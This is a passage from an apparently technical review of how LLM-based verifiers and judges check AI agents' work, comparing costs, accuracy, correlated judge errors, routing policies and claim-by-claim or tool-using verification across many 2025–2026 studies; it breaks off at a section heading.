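With GPT-5, all three judges together cost about 5 cents per attempt, or 5% of the total cost. They agreed with humans on 83.3% of attempts, accepting 16.7% of the failed ones and rejecting 18.4% of the successful ones. Each wrong rejection discarded an attempt that cost almost 20 times as much as checking it, so a more expensive check could easily have paid for itself.

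A more thorough check of the same kind of work can take many more model calls. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a system that made more than 60 calls to judge one typical attempt with 47 screenshots. The system runs the heaviest steps in parallel, which limits the wait but does not lower the cost.

Two other studies let us compare checks with and without tools. *HALLMARK* estimates the price of checking references in papers. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had verifiers check whether an agent's work met a list of requirements. Their verifier, Gandalf, is an agent that opens files and runs code. They compared it with Archipelago, which extracts the contents of changed files and makes one model call for each requirement.

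| What was checked | Model | Price of 1,000 checks without tools | Price of 1,000 checks with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | GPT-5.1 | $1.55 | $5.61 |
| References | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 | $13.25 |
| Investment-banking work | Gemini 3 Flash | $18.97 | $3.98 |
| Personal-assistant work | Gemini 3 Flash | $3.86 | $19.39 |

Gandalf, the tool-using check, was cheaper on the banking work because it opened each file once and then checked about 50 requirements. Archipelago resent the extracted material to the model for every requirement, which was expensive because the banking files were large spreadsheets and presentations. AutoRubric, another verifier without access to the files, resent the record of the agent's whole attempt each time. With GPT-5.4, it cost $189 on one task before the researchers stopped it.

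Gandalf was also slightly more accurate than Archipelago on the banking work, with 9.2% of its verdicts wrong compared with 10.3%. On the assistant work, Gandalf cost more than Archipelago but was much more accurate, with 5.3% of its verdicts wrong compared with 21.8%. AutoRubric got only 7.6% wrong on the assistant work, at about a fifth of Gandalf's price. Using Gandalf instead of AutoRubric for all 396 requirements would have cost $6.25 more and prevented about nine errors, or roughly 70 cents per error.

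Grouping requirements saves money but can reduce accuracy. On the banking work, Gandalf cost $9.87 with up to 64 requirements per session, $25.72 with up to 16 and $71.85 with up to four. Its accuracy improved slightly when the limit was lowered from 64 to 16, but lowering it further didn't help. DeepFact-Eval became less accurate as it checked more claims at once, so a developer needs to test how many checks a particular verifier can group before its accuracy suffers.

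Trębacz reports that OpenAI's reviewer found a large share of known serious bugs using a small fraction of the tokens needed to write the code, and that extra tokens mostly reduced false alarms. The test covered only bugs that an earlier reviewer had found, so it could not show whether a longer check would find new ones.

A very small token budget may leave no room for verification. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) compared a simple question-answering system with one that planned its search and verified its answers, both using GPT-5.4 mini. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the simple system got 18% of questions right and the verifying system got 0.1%, because planning used up its budget. With limits of 1,500 tokens or more, the verifying system did better.

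### The cost of false alarms

For reference checks, human review of the flagged references is a larger expense than model fees. Database lookups raised the share of invented references that GPT-5.1 caught from 84% to 97%, but they also raised the share of genuine references it flagged from 41% to 48%. In a set of 1,000 references, 20 of them invented, the lookups would catch about three more invented references and cause about 66 more false alarms. At two minutes per flag, reviewing the extra flags would take more than two hours, while the extra model fees would be about $4.

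Many of these false alarms occur because the model tends to flag a reference as soon as one database has no record of it, although no database is complete. *HALLMARK* tested two rules on the same three databases. The first rule, which flagged a reference if any database lacked it, wrongly flagged 73% of genuine references. The second, which flagged a reference only if all three lacked it, cut that to 5%. But the second rule caught only 25% of invented references, compared with 84% for the first, because many invented references are real papers with altered details.

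A cheap program can do most of the checking before a model is used. In one of *HALLMARK*'s systems, a rule-based program settled about 86% of references and passed the rest to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could use tools. Together they caught 99% of invented references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of genuine ones, counting references that neither could settle as flagged. The researchers developed the program alongside the benchmark and treat this result as a best case.

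### Pricing delays and mistakes

The delay a verifier adds can cost more than its model fees. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a verifier that checks an airline-booking agent's actions against company policy before they take effect. Across 200 simulated conversations, it added about 1 cent per conversation in model fees and an average delay of 13 seconds with GPT-5.4 or 45 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a customer's time is worth $60 an hour, 13 seconds costs about 22 cents. Using GPT-5.4 mini as the verifier cut the typical delay for an approved action from 7.9 seconds to 2.6.

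The verifier's design also affects how long grading takes. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) presents Sauron, which fetches only the evidence needed to check each requirement. Sauron took 17 minutes to grade ten agent attempts one after another, while Gandalf took 71. Across eight models, Sauron was also about 20% cheaper and slightly more accurate.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put all these costs in dollars. For each question, the total is

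price of the model + waiting time × price of waiting + price of an error if the answer is wrong

One comparison tested six models on difficult maths problems. If waiting cost nothing, the more expensive models that reason before answering were the better choice once a mistake cost more than 1 cent. If waiting cost $10 a minute, they were the better choice only when a mistake cost more than $10. The models were answering questions rather than checking answers, but a developer choosing a verifier faces the same trade-off.

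The price of an error is the hardest number to find. Zellinger and Thomson estimate it for medical diagnosis by assuming that a malpractice suit costs $500,000, that two-thirds of suits involve a real error, that there is one suit per 100,000 diagnoses, and that 1% of diagnoses are wrong:

$500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ 1/100 ≈ $333

This estimate is low because it counts only legal costs, not the harm to patients who never sue. Even so, a check that adds $1 per diagnosis would pay for itself if it prevented one extra error in every 333 diagnoses. For a shop's search engine, where they suggest an error might cost $1, the same check could never save more than it costs.

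Zellinger and Thomson also found that sending every question to a large model often beat trying a small one first, even when a mistake cost as little as 10 cents. The result depended on how well the system detected the small model's mistakes. When the first model was Llama 3.1 405B, trying it before the large one was better until a mistake cost $10,000.

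## Does routing beat a fixed choice of verifiers?

Suppose a system calls three verifiers on every answer and reaches the right verdict 90% of the time. A developer adds a router that calls only one verifier per answer, which cuts the number of calls by two-thirds, and accuracy stays at 90%. But if one of the three verifiers is right 90% of the time by itself, the developer could call that one every time and make just as few calls without a router.

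The fair comparison is therefore with the best fixed policy, not with calling every verifier. Finding that policy takes some work, since seven verifiers can form 127 different sets. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ROUTEAUDIT*, add two conditions:

- The fixed policies should include calling nothing and giving no answer, which is the best choice when a call costs more than a right answer is worth. Hu and colleagues left this option out of an early analysis, and 12 of its 28 comparisons wrongly suggested that a router could help.
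- The router and the fixed policy should combine verdicts in the same way. Otherwise, a better rule for combining verdicts can look like better routing.

### Why extra verifiers may add little

A small fixed set can match a large one when the verifiers make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026) measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine LLM judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer.

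Kohli used the correlation between two judges' errors, φ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always wrong on the same items. With *k* judges and an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that number above 2.6.

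The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had erred independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets and on RewardBench, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Some items are ambiguous, but even on those where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

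Judges from different companies still made correlated errors. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation (0.60). Picking a verifier from a different family than the generator, as advised earlier, may still help, but a developer should measure whether the two models' errors differ. Asking the judges to reason in writing made their errors slightly more alike.

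Voting can even lower accuracy. Iyengar found that at least six of eight LLM judges accepted a third of the wrong answers in a set of MATH solutions. On GPQA, a majority vote got about 43% of answers right, compared with 46–49% for a single judge call. Feng and colleagues found that averaging the scores of all 50 reward models in their pool lowered accuracy.

All of these judges were language models or reward models. Search results or program output could break the pattern, because they add evidence that the models don't share.

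### Copies, complements and specialists

Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, propose a way to work out which judges are worth calling. They sort them into three roles:

- A copy adds nothing once the other judges' verdicts are known.
- A complement improves the predictions across the whole dataset.
- A specialist improves them only on some recognisable group of items.

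A judge's role depends on the other judges on the panel. For example, a second prompt for the same model might complement the panel if used without the first, but duplicate the first if both are used.

To assign the roles, Zhu and colleagues run every judge on a set of labelled items and build a table of how often answers with each pattern of verdicts were correct. If judge A accepts an answer, judge B rejects it, and 30% of the labelled answers with that pattern were correct, the system predicts a 30% chance that a new answer with the same pattern is correct. Its error is the squared difference between the prediction and the truth. A 30% prediction has an error of 0.09 (0.3²) if the answer is wrong and 0.49 (0.7²) if it is right.

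The system starts with no judges and adds the most useful one, as long as

reduction in average squared error − λ × cost of the judge > 0.005

It measures the reduction on labelled items that it did not use to build the table. Once no judge passes, it repeats the search within each group of items to find specialists. Each new item goes to the fixed panel and any specialists for its group.

The system must identify an item's group before it calls the specialist. In the JailbreakBench test, where judges decide whether a response is safe, routing responses by their human labels would be cheating, since those labels are the answers. Zhu and colleagues instead used the output of a GPT-4 safety classifier. They counted it as free because it came with the dataset, but they note that a developer who had to run such a classifier should add its cost.

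The experiments used open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and DeepSeek V4 Flash, with results averaged over ten random splits of each dataset. In the table, an LLM call costs 1 unit and running a program such as a test suite costs 0.1.

| Dataset | What the judges assess | Best single judge | All judges | Zhu and colleagues' policy | Cost of policy | Cost of all judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
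| LLMBar | Which answer follows an instruction better | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% | 3.46 | 7 |
| JailbreakBench | Whether a response is safe | 83.5% | 84.1% | 85.3% | 2.29 | 7 |
| GSM8K, hard cases | Whether the reasoning is valid | 62.5% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 2.90 | 6.1 |
| MBPP | Whether a short program will pass hidden tests | 97.7% | 96.2% | 99.0% | 1.52 | 6.1 |
| Arena100K | Which chat answer people prefer | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 1 | 7 |
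| MATH-500 | Whether a maths answer is right | 91.7% | 93.1% | 92.0% | 1.70 | 5 |

The best policy varied widely by dataset. On Arena100K, the system kept one judge because adding the others made its predictions worse. On MATH-500, calling every judge gave the best results. On LLMBar, the system's policy beat calling every judge by 6.4 points, with about half the calls.

The method also handled redundant judges well. When Zhu and colleagues added four exact copies of the DeepSeek judge to the LLMBar pool, the system ignored them. A rival method that weighted all the judges by estimated reliability did much worse because it counted the same opinion five times.

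### How much of the gain came from routing?

Much of the gain in the table came from choosing a good fixed panel. The system found no useful specialists on MBPP, so every program went to the same judges. It beat the best single judge by only 1.3 percentage points (99.0% against 97.7%), or about two of the 150 test programs. The cheap test suite was an option, but the reported costs imply that only two of the ten panels included it. The 99% result is therefore not evidence that either routing or running the code helps.

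LLMBar looks like a better case for routing, because the system often sent different groups of its items to different judges. One group is natural and the others are adversarial, meaning that the worse answer has some misleading appeal. A deployed router would have to guess the group, though, because a developer's users won't label their requests as adversarial.

The specialists may not have helped on LLMBar. When Zhu and colleagues raised the threshold for adding a judge from 0.005 to 0.02, accuracy rose from 73.3% to 74.4% and the average number of calls fell to exactly 2.00, as it would with a fixed pair and no specialists. The pair was probably DeepSeek and Prometheus, a small model trained for judging, since both were in the fixed panel in all ten splits at the lower threshold. If the higher threshold did produce a fixed pair, that pair did at least as well as the routed policy with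 42% fewer calls.

In the only direct comparison, on JailbreakBench, adding specialists raised accuracy from 82.6% to 85.3%, a gain of about 4 of the 149 test responses, and required 0.39 extra calls per response. But the fixed panel without specialists was worse than the best single judge, and the specialists' lead over that judge was fewer than three responses. A trained method that combined all seven verdicts reached 84.5% accuracy, with slightly lower squared error than the routed policy.

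The choice of specialists was also unstable. On JailbreakBench, every specialist was chosen in fewer than half of the ten splits, and Zhu and colleagues advise developers in this position to use only the fixed judge until they have more labelled data. Their results support choosing verifiers carefully for each dataset much more strongly than they support choosing them item by item.

### A negative result on school maths

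Hu and colleagues compared routers directly with every fixed policy, and no router won at their main price. They used 1,319 test problems from GSM8K. A small model, either Qwen3.5-0.8B or Qwen3.5-2B, answered each problem, and so did the larger Qwen3-4B. There were three verifiers:

| Verifier | What it does |
|---|---|
| Small self-check | The small model estimates whether its own answer is right. |
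| Cross-check | A program tests whether the two models' answers match, and Qwen3-4B judges between them. |
| Large self-check | Qwen3-4B estimates whether its own answer is right. |

A small neural network used the verdicts to decide which of the two answers to submit. Hu and colleagues ran the experiment with the first two verifiers in the table and then with all three. At the main price, the score for each policy was

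score = accuracy − 0.1 × (verifiers called / verifiers available)

so calling every verifier cost as much as losing 10 points of accuracy.

They trained 480 routers, 120 in each of the four set-ups, by combining six training methods, four kinds of input and five random seeds. A router could use the problem and the results of any checks it had already run. The table shows scores at the main price, multiplied by 100. The "chosen router" is the one that did best on separate data, and "perfect choice" is the best set of verifiers for each problem, chosen with hindsight.

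| Small model | Verifiers available | Calling all of them | Best fixed policy | Chosen router | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 2 | 79.69 | 84.69 | 84.69 | 85.75 |
| 0.8B | 3 | 79.69 | 86.36 | 86.20 | 87.42 |
| 2B | 2 | 79.84 | 84.84 | 84.84 | 86.43 |
| 2B | 3 | 79.78 | 86.45 | 86.39 | 88.10 |

The chosen routers gained nothing over the best fixed policy, which was always to call the cross-check alone. With two verifiers, the chosen router had learned to call the cross-check every time. The chosen routers do look 5 to 7 points better than a policy of calling every verifier.

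Older routers from the same project, which combined verdicts by different rules, did worse. They made fewer calls than a fixed pair of verifiers but were 4 to 17 points less accurate, mainly because they accepted the small model's self-check too readily.

Hu and colleagues also tried 16 other prices. In 9 of the 64 combinations of price and set-up, at least one router beat the best fixed policy, by up to 3.1 points. But those routers were identified only after the test, and the routers chosen in advance showed no statistically reliable gain at any price.

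### Why there was little to gain

The cross-check alone was as accurate as all the verifiers together, at nearly 90%. Always submitting Qwen3-4B's answer would have been right on 89.3% of problems, so the verifiers together added at most half a point. Perfect choice would have added only 1.1 to 1.7 points to the score of the best fixed policy, so no router could have improved accuracy much here.

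Shared errors are part of the explanation. The correlation between the small self-check's errors and the cross-check's was 0.57 with the 0.8B model and 0.72 with the 2B model. The correlation between the two self-checks' errors was 0.88 with either model. Hu and colleagues did not measure the correlation between the errors of the cross-check and the large self-check, which both use Qwen3-4B.

The 0.88 figures may be unreliable. The large self-check's error rate rose from 38% to 55% when the 0.8B model replaced the 2B one, even though this check doesn't use the small model's answer. Hu and colleagues may have scored both self-checks by whether the small model was right. If so, two checks that accept nearly every answer would seem to make the same mistakes.

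The study could also easily have missed a modest gain. Its simulations put the chance of detecting a true 3-point gain at 44% and a true 1-point gain at less than 3%. One reason is that it made hundreds of comparisons, so each had to meet a strict standard to keep false positives rare. The lack of a reliable gain is therefore only weak evidence against routing, although the best routers settled on a fixed policy, which also suggests that routing added little.

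More importantly, the study covers only one type of task, school maths. All three verifiers examine the same stored answers, some share an answer-reading program or the weights of Qwen3-4B, and none of them runs code or searches the web. The study is good evidence that routing among similar verifiers on school maths is not worth the trouble, but it does not test routing between task types.

### Do the two studies disagree?

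Zhu and colleagues recommend routing in some cases, and Hu and colleagues found no benefit from it, but the two studies' data are compatible. Both found that a small fixed set could match or beat a full panel. Zhu and colleagues used judges from several model families and datasets with distinct groups of items, so specialists had more chance to help. Even there, the direct evidence for specialists consists of only a few responses.

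The studies also used different baselines. Zhu and colleagues compared their policy with the best single judge, the full panel and several panels of similar size, but not with every possible fixed set. This matters most on LLMBar, where a fixed pair may have been the best policy.

Routing can still help within one type of task if some answers need much more checking than others, as BudgetVerify's savings on financial questions suggest. Neither study mixed factual, coding and reasoning items. Routing by task type should be most likely to beat a fixed verifier on such a mix, because a test suite that works well for code can't check a biography.

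### What happens when the tasks are mixed

The system in *ORACLE* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) handles a mix of task types: software issues from SWE-bench Verified, customer-service tasks from τ²-bench and command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. It sends each task to one of two Qwen models and uses a verifier's verdict on the finished work to learn which model to choose next time.

The system picks a verifier by comparing the request with five examples of each task type. It chose the right verifier for 97–99% of tasks. The table shows each method's gain in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points, over choosing a model at random.

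| Tasks | Software checker for everything | Verifier chosen by task type | Best verifier for each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | +17.9 | +17.9 | +18.0 |
| τ²-bench | −0.2 | +8.9 | +9.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +0.1 | +9.9 | +10.0 |

Routing by type clearly worked, but it beat a very poor fixed policy. That policy's software checker marks any task without a code patch as a failure, so it gave the system no useful feedback on the other two types. A fairer comparison would use a fixed policy that can assess all the tasks, such as an LLM judge or all three checkers together. The verifiers were also the benchmarks' own graders, which a deployed system would not have. The experiment measured the choice of generator rather than the accuracy of the verdicts.

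These results show that a router can easily distinguish very different types of task. It is harder to establish whether the router can improve on a simple table that assigns a verifier to each type.

Research on routing questions between generators suggests that a table assigning one model to each task type is hard to beat. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) tested 14 models on 294 questions of seven types in three languages. The best single model answered 245 correctly in both of two runs. Other models could answer 29 of the questions it missed, and picking one model for each task type recovered 21 of them. A cheaper version of the table answered 262 questions correctly for $3.33, compared with $7.69 for the best single model.

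Lee built and tested the table on the same questions, which inflates its score. The questions for each task type also came from a single benchmark, so the table may have matched models to benchmarks rather than to task types.

A larger comparison points the same way. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives these average scores from LLMRouterBench, a collection of 21 datasets and 33 models:

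| How the model was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always the best single model | 68.0 |
| Best router | 71.9 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 73.1 |
| Best model for each question, chosen with hindsight | 91.6 |

The best router did slightly worse than a fixed choice for each dataset, just as RewardAgent's router did worse than a fixed verifier for each benchmark. Choosing a model for each question could in principle add far more, but part of that 91.6 is probably luck, since one of 33 models will often happen to be right. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 routers and found that they mostly learned which models were good at which broad kinds of question, but struggled to predict which model would succeed on a particular hard question.

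Verifiers could differ from generators in this respect. Two language models are trained on much of the same text, whereas a search engine and a test suite provide quite different evidence. That difference might make the table by task type more valuable and might also increase the potential gain from routing item by item.

### A test that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would have to mix task types, use verifiers that fail in different ways, and include the best fixed policy as a baseline. It could work like this:

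1. Collect factual, coding and reasoning answers from a current generator. Each type should come from several sources, so that a router can't succeed by recognising a benchmark.
2. Choose verifiers that rely on different evidence, such as a single-pass judge, an agent that searches and an agent that runs code. Measure how often they are wrong on the same answers.
3. Run every verifier on every answer, so that every policy can use the same verdicts.
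4. On one part of the data, pick the best fixed set of verifiers, pick the best set for each task type, and train the router.
5. Compare all three on the remaining answers, with the same rule for combining verdicts. Count the router's own cost, and repeat the comparison for several prices of a mistake.

Comparing the best fixed set of verifiers with a table of the best set for each task type would show how much choosing by task type helps. Comparing the table with the router would show whether looking at individual items helps further, or whether misrouting cancels the benefit. Comparing the router with the best choice for each item, made with hindsight, would show how much improvement was still possible.

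Verifiers for code can fail in different ways. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) points out that running code can give brittle results, while a judge that only reads a patch may respond to its style.

The experiment should also use strong judges, because weak ones can make routing look more useful than it is. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with and without written reasoning. Larger judges had less to gain from the reasoning because even without it they did better than smaller judges.

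Detecting a small gain takes a large sample. Suppose two policies differ on 10% of answers, with one right and the other wrong. A single planned comparison would then need about 860 answers for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain, and about 7,800 for a 1-point gain. Separate conclusions about facts, code and reasoning would need that many answers of each type.

The researchers should also run the verifiers more than once, because a router that wins by a point in one run could easily lose in the next. When Lee repeated an identical experiment, 5.4% of the individual results changed between right and wrong, even with the models' randomness set to zero.

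## How should an answer that mixes facts, code and reasoning be checked?

Suppose a company enters a new market only if the market is growing by at least 15% a year. It asks a generator for a report on electric bicycles, which contains:

- Two figures with sources. The market was worth €400 million in 2023 and €484 million in 2025.
- A spreadsheet with a cell called "Annual growth". The formula divides the 2025 figure by the 2023 figure and subtracts one, which gives 21%.
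- A recommendation to enter the market, because 21% is above 15%.

Both figures are right, but the recommendation is wrong. The market grew by 21% over two years, which is only 10% a year.

A router that gives the whole report one label could easily miss this mistake. If the label is "fact", a search agent confirms both figures. If it is "code", the verifier runs the formula, which returns 21% without an error. If it is "reasoning", a single-pass check confirms that 21% is above 15%. Even all three checks together might miss the mistake, because it is a mismatch between the formula and the name of its cell.

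### Checking one claim at a time

A router could instead handle each claim separately, in four steps:

1. Split the report into claims and note which ones depend on others.
2. Label each claim with the kind of evidence that could settle it.
3. Check the claims, starting with those that others depend on.
4. Combine the verdicts.

| Claim | Check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The market was worth €400 million in 2023. | Find the cited source. | Right |
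| The market was worth €484 million in 2025. | Find the cited source. | Right |
| Annual growth is 21%. | Recalculate it from the two figures, for the period the cell names. | Wrong (10%) |
| The company should enter the market. | Apply the 15% rule to the corrected growth rate. | Wrong |

This answer is harder to split into claims than a biography, because the recommendation makes sense only alongside the growth rate. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a model identifies the relationships in a sentence before splitting it and keeps them in the resulting claims.

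*CECOR* (2026) turns a claim into a short program with three kinds of step: questions answered from the evidence, yes-or-no checks, and conclusions that combine earlier steps. For the market report, the questions would retrieve the two figures, a check would test whether the formula gives yearly growth, and the conclusion would compare the result with 15%. CECOR uses these programs to plant errors in training data, but a router could use the same structure.

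One claim may need several checks. A generator could type "10%" into a spreadsheet's growth cell, which would look right but wouldn't update when the figures changed. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of document tasks, catches this kind of error with a program that checks whether the cell contains a formula and then recalculates the expected total. The program also requires the formula to use SUMIF or SUMPRODUCT, so it could reject a correct total calculated another way.

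*Beyond the Text* (2026) applies claim-by-claim checking to research papers written by agents. It checks some claims against the code and others by running the code. Before each run, a model writes down the claim to be tested, the expected observation and when to stop.

The simplest way to combine verdicts is to reject the whole answer if any claim fails, as *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) does. This rule would rightly reject the market report, but it would also reject a report whose only mistake was in a footnote. A more useful system would recheck whatever depends on the failed claim. If the correct growth rate had been 18%, for example, the recommendation would still have held. False alarms also affect dependent claims, so a verifier that wrongly rejected the 2025 figure would cast doubt on the growth rate and the recommendation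 too.

*ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) describes a router for finance that sends ordinary text claims to a model that looks for support in the source, and numerical claims to stricter checks of value, unit and scale. Those checks would catch a figure in billions that should be in millions, but aren't designed to detect that a growth rate covers two years instead of one.

The system found support for 87.4% of 23,093 claims in financial advice and 69.6% of 3,082 claims in answers to general questions. Saxena and colleagues have not yet compared its verdicts with human judgments or with a simpler system, so we can't tell whether the verdicts were right. The evidence in the financial test also included the agents' own logs, so one agent's early mistake could count as support for a later claim.

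### Several verifiers side by side

A system can avoid splitting the answer by running several verifiers on all of it, each with a different job. Awadallah and colleagues did this with the three judges that filtered Fara-7B's training data:

- The judge that reads the actions and answer asks whether they match the request. For a shopping task, it checks whether the agent found the right product page.
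- The judge that uses criteria writes them itself, gives them different numbers of points, and passes attempts that earn more than 80% of the total.
- The screenshot judge picks the most informative images and checks the answer against them. It can catch an invented calorie count for a smoothie, for example.

They concluded that no single verifier was enough, because tasks that involve actions often need the screenshots, while questions depend more on the criteria. Their description of the judges gives no rule for combining the three verdicts. They measured agreement with humans only for the combined verdict, which doesn't show how much each judge adds.

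Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026), in *MultiVerse*, do give a rule. MultiVerse is a benchmark of 796 tasks in which agents use simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Stripe. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every verifier that applies to the task:

| Verifier | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Assertion code | A program tests the final state of the services, such as whether the agent sent exactly one reply. |
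| Database judge | A language model compares the agent's changes with those in a reference solution, allowing for valid alternatives. |
| Response judge | A language model compares the final message to the user with a reference message. |
| Instruction judge | A language model checks whether the agent followed instructions about how to do the task. |

Each judge's verdict is usually the majority of three votes by Gemini 3.1 Pro. In an audit, human reviewers agreed with the database judge on 97.5% of checks, the response judge on 92% and the instruction judge on 100%. If the judges' errors are independent, all three verdicts would be right on about 90% of attempts that need all three.

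The instruction judge added to the other checks, since 30.6% of the failed attempts on tasks with special instructions failed only its check.

The assertion code and the database judge examine the same final state, so a disagreement suggests that one is wrong. Yang and colleagues used these disagreements to find and correct assertions that were too strict. From a language model's review of a sample, they estimate that the assertion code wrongly rejected 2.1% of attempts before the correction. At that rate, about 1,500 of the study's 71,280 attempts would have been wrongly rejected. Comparing the two verifiers can't reveal errors that both made.

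MultiVerse doesn't need a router because people prepared the verifiers for each task in advance. About 300 annotators created the tasks, and each task has a reference solution. A company that has just asked for a market report has no reference solution to compare the report with.

### One agent with every tool

A general agent needs less preparation because it chooses its checks as it works. For example, Sauron, the verifier in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, runs Python to check a formula or a calculated value. Its instructions forbid it to give credit just because an agent claims to have done something. *Verify by Doing* (2026) describes an evaluator that writes its own small programs to check office files. One tests whether a workbook contains a real pivot table, which you can't tell from the totals on the screen.

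Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*, tested this design on long office and coding tasks. The same model wrote ten attempts at each task and then verified them, without an answer key or the grading criteria. Verification has four steps:

1. A "disagreement resolver" finds claims on which the attempts differ and looks for evidence that would settle them.
2. A "consensus challenger", working separately, looks for ways in which the claims shared by all ten attempts could be wrong. It also looks for requirements that every attempt missed.
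3. The model starts afresh with both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and lists corrections. It leaves a claim open if the evidence doesn't settle it.
4. It makes the corrections.

In one illustration, two reports gave a company's revenue as 100 million, based on a draft, and a third gave 120 million, based on the final accounts. All three gave the currency as dollars. The resolver used the version history to choose 120 million, and the challenger found in the source that the currency was actually euros.

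Both steps matter because agreement between attempts is a poor guide to correctness. On APEX-Agents, a set of banking, law and consulting tasks, 34% of the values that all ten of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts agreed on were wrong. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time.

The verifier needs guidance on what to look for as well as tools to run the checks. The researchers therefore wrote 18 "skills", short text files that describe common failures and how to test for them, some with scripts attached. For example, one describes how to check that a growth rate covers the years in its label, which would catch the mistake in the market report.

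The table shows Claude Opus 4.8's scores on each benchmark's own scale. The "tools only" verifier had the same files and tools but just one general instruction.

| Benchmark | Work | One attempt | Best attempt, tools only | Best attempt, VeriHarness | VeriHarness with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Memos, financial models and written answers | 35.8 | 38.1 | 41.2 | 47.5 |
| Workspace-Bench Lite | Documents and files | 60.5 | 63.4 | 65.0 | 67.3 |
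| WorkBuddy Bench | Code, office files and web pages | 79.0 | 80.9 | 83.0 | 83.7 |
| SpreadsheetBench 2 | Business spreadsheets | 30.1 | 31.8 | 33.4 | 34.3 |
| JobBench | Files for 35 occupations | 42.8 | 43.9 | 46.1 | 47.6 |
| Average | | 49.6 | 51.6 | 53.7 | 56.1 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash's average rose by a similar amount, from 47.2 to 53.4. Tools alone gave about half the gain from picking the best attempt, so the procedure and the skills mattered about as much as access to evidence. Removing the skills from the full system lowered Opus's average from 56.1 to 53.8.

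Picking the best attempt cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Opus, and making the corrections cost about three times as much. This was cheaper than most of the methods that only read the attempts, which had to reread long records at every call. But these prices exclude generating the ten attempts. The researchers spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each, so generating ten costs far more than choosing between them.

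The verifier had no internet access, so the experiment tested whether it could trace a figure to a file it already had. Checking the market report's sources could require a search.

The challenger's main weakness was stopping too early. It never rejected a shared claim that was right, but it did approve shared errors. In about 70% of those cases, it had checked a correct intermediate result and missed a mistake in a later step. In the market report, this would mean confirming the two figures without checking the growth rate.

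Some skills can come from past failures instead of human experts. In a separate test, Opus read the grader's feedback on failed tasks and revised the skills. On new tasks, it scored 6.8 points higher on APEX-Agents and 3.7 points higher on SpreadsheetBench 2 with the revised skills than with the human-written ones. On both benchmarks, the revised skills included a warning not to treat a recalculation as confirmation just because it matches the other attempts.

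### A new verifier for each task

A coding agent can also write a program to check each task. VerifierBench showed that such programs often reject correct work. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tried to improve them by giving a coding agent called OpenCode three kinds of help:

- A list of the evidence that the program will receive. If the final files or database can settle a requirement, they take priority over what the agent wrote about its work. If no evidence can settle it, the program leaves it unchecked.
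- A library of 19,603 rules on finance, law, airlines and banking, which the agent can search for requirements that the task doesn't mention.
- Nine principles for writing verifiers. One is to make each check as loose as possible while still telling right answers from wrong ones.

The next table shows how well the programs agreed with the benchmarks' own graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. A missing verdict counts as a mistake. All the agents used the same model, GLM-5.2.

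| Benchmark | Tasks | OpenCode alone | Best of seven agents without help | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 58 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 138 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command line) | 33 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 39 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

The last two benchmarks are the fairest test of Veritas, because the researchers developed it on tasks from the first two. On one TB-Science task, OpenCode's program accepted a placeholder that always located damage at the centre of a plate. Veritas's program tested the placeholder with damage at several known points and rejected it.

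The writing principles mattered most. Without them, kappa on the customer-service tasks fell from 0.79 to 0.25, well below the score for OpenCode alone, because the agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct work. Even with the principles, Veritas was too strict. Its programs accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench.

Veritas also helped less with one of the strongest models. Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash did better in Veritas than in their developers' own coding agents, but GPT-5.6-sol did better in OpenAI's Codex on all three benchmarks with enough results to compare.

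Writing a program to check a single market report is probably too much work. But if a report arrives every month in the same format, a program could test the growth formula each time with almost no extra work. The recommendation is harder to test this way because the program would need an explicit rule, such as the 15% minimum.

### Do judges that can act beat judges that only read?

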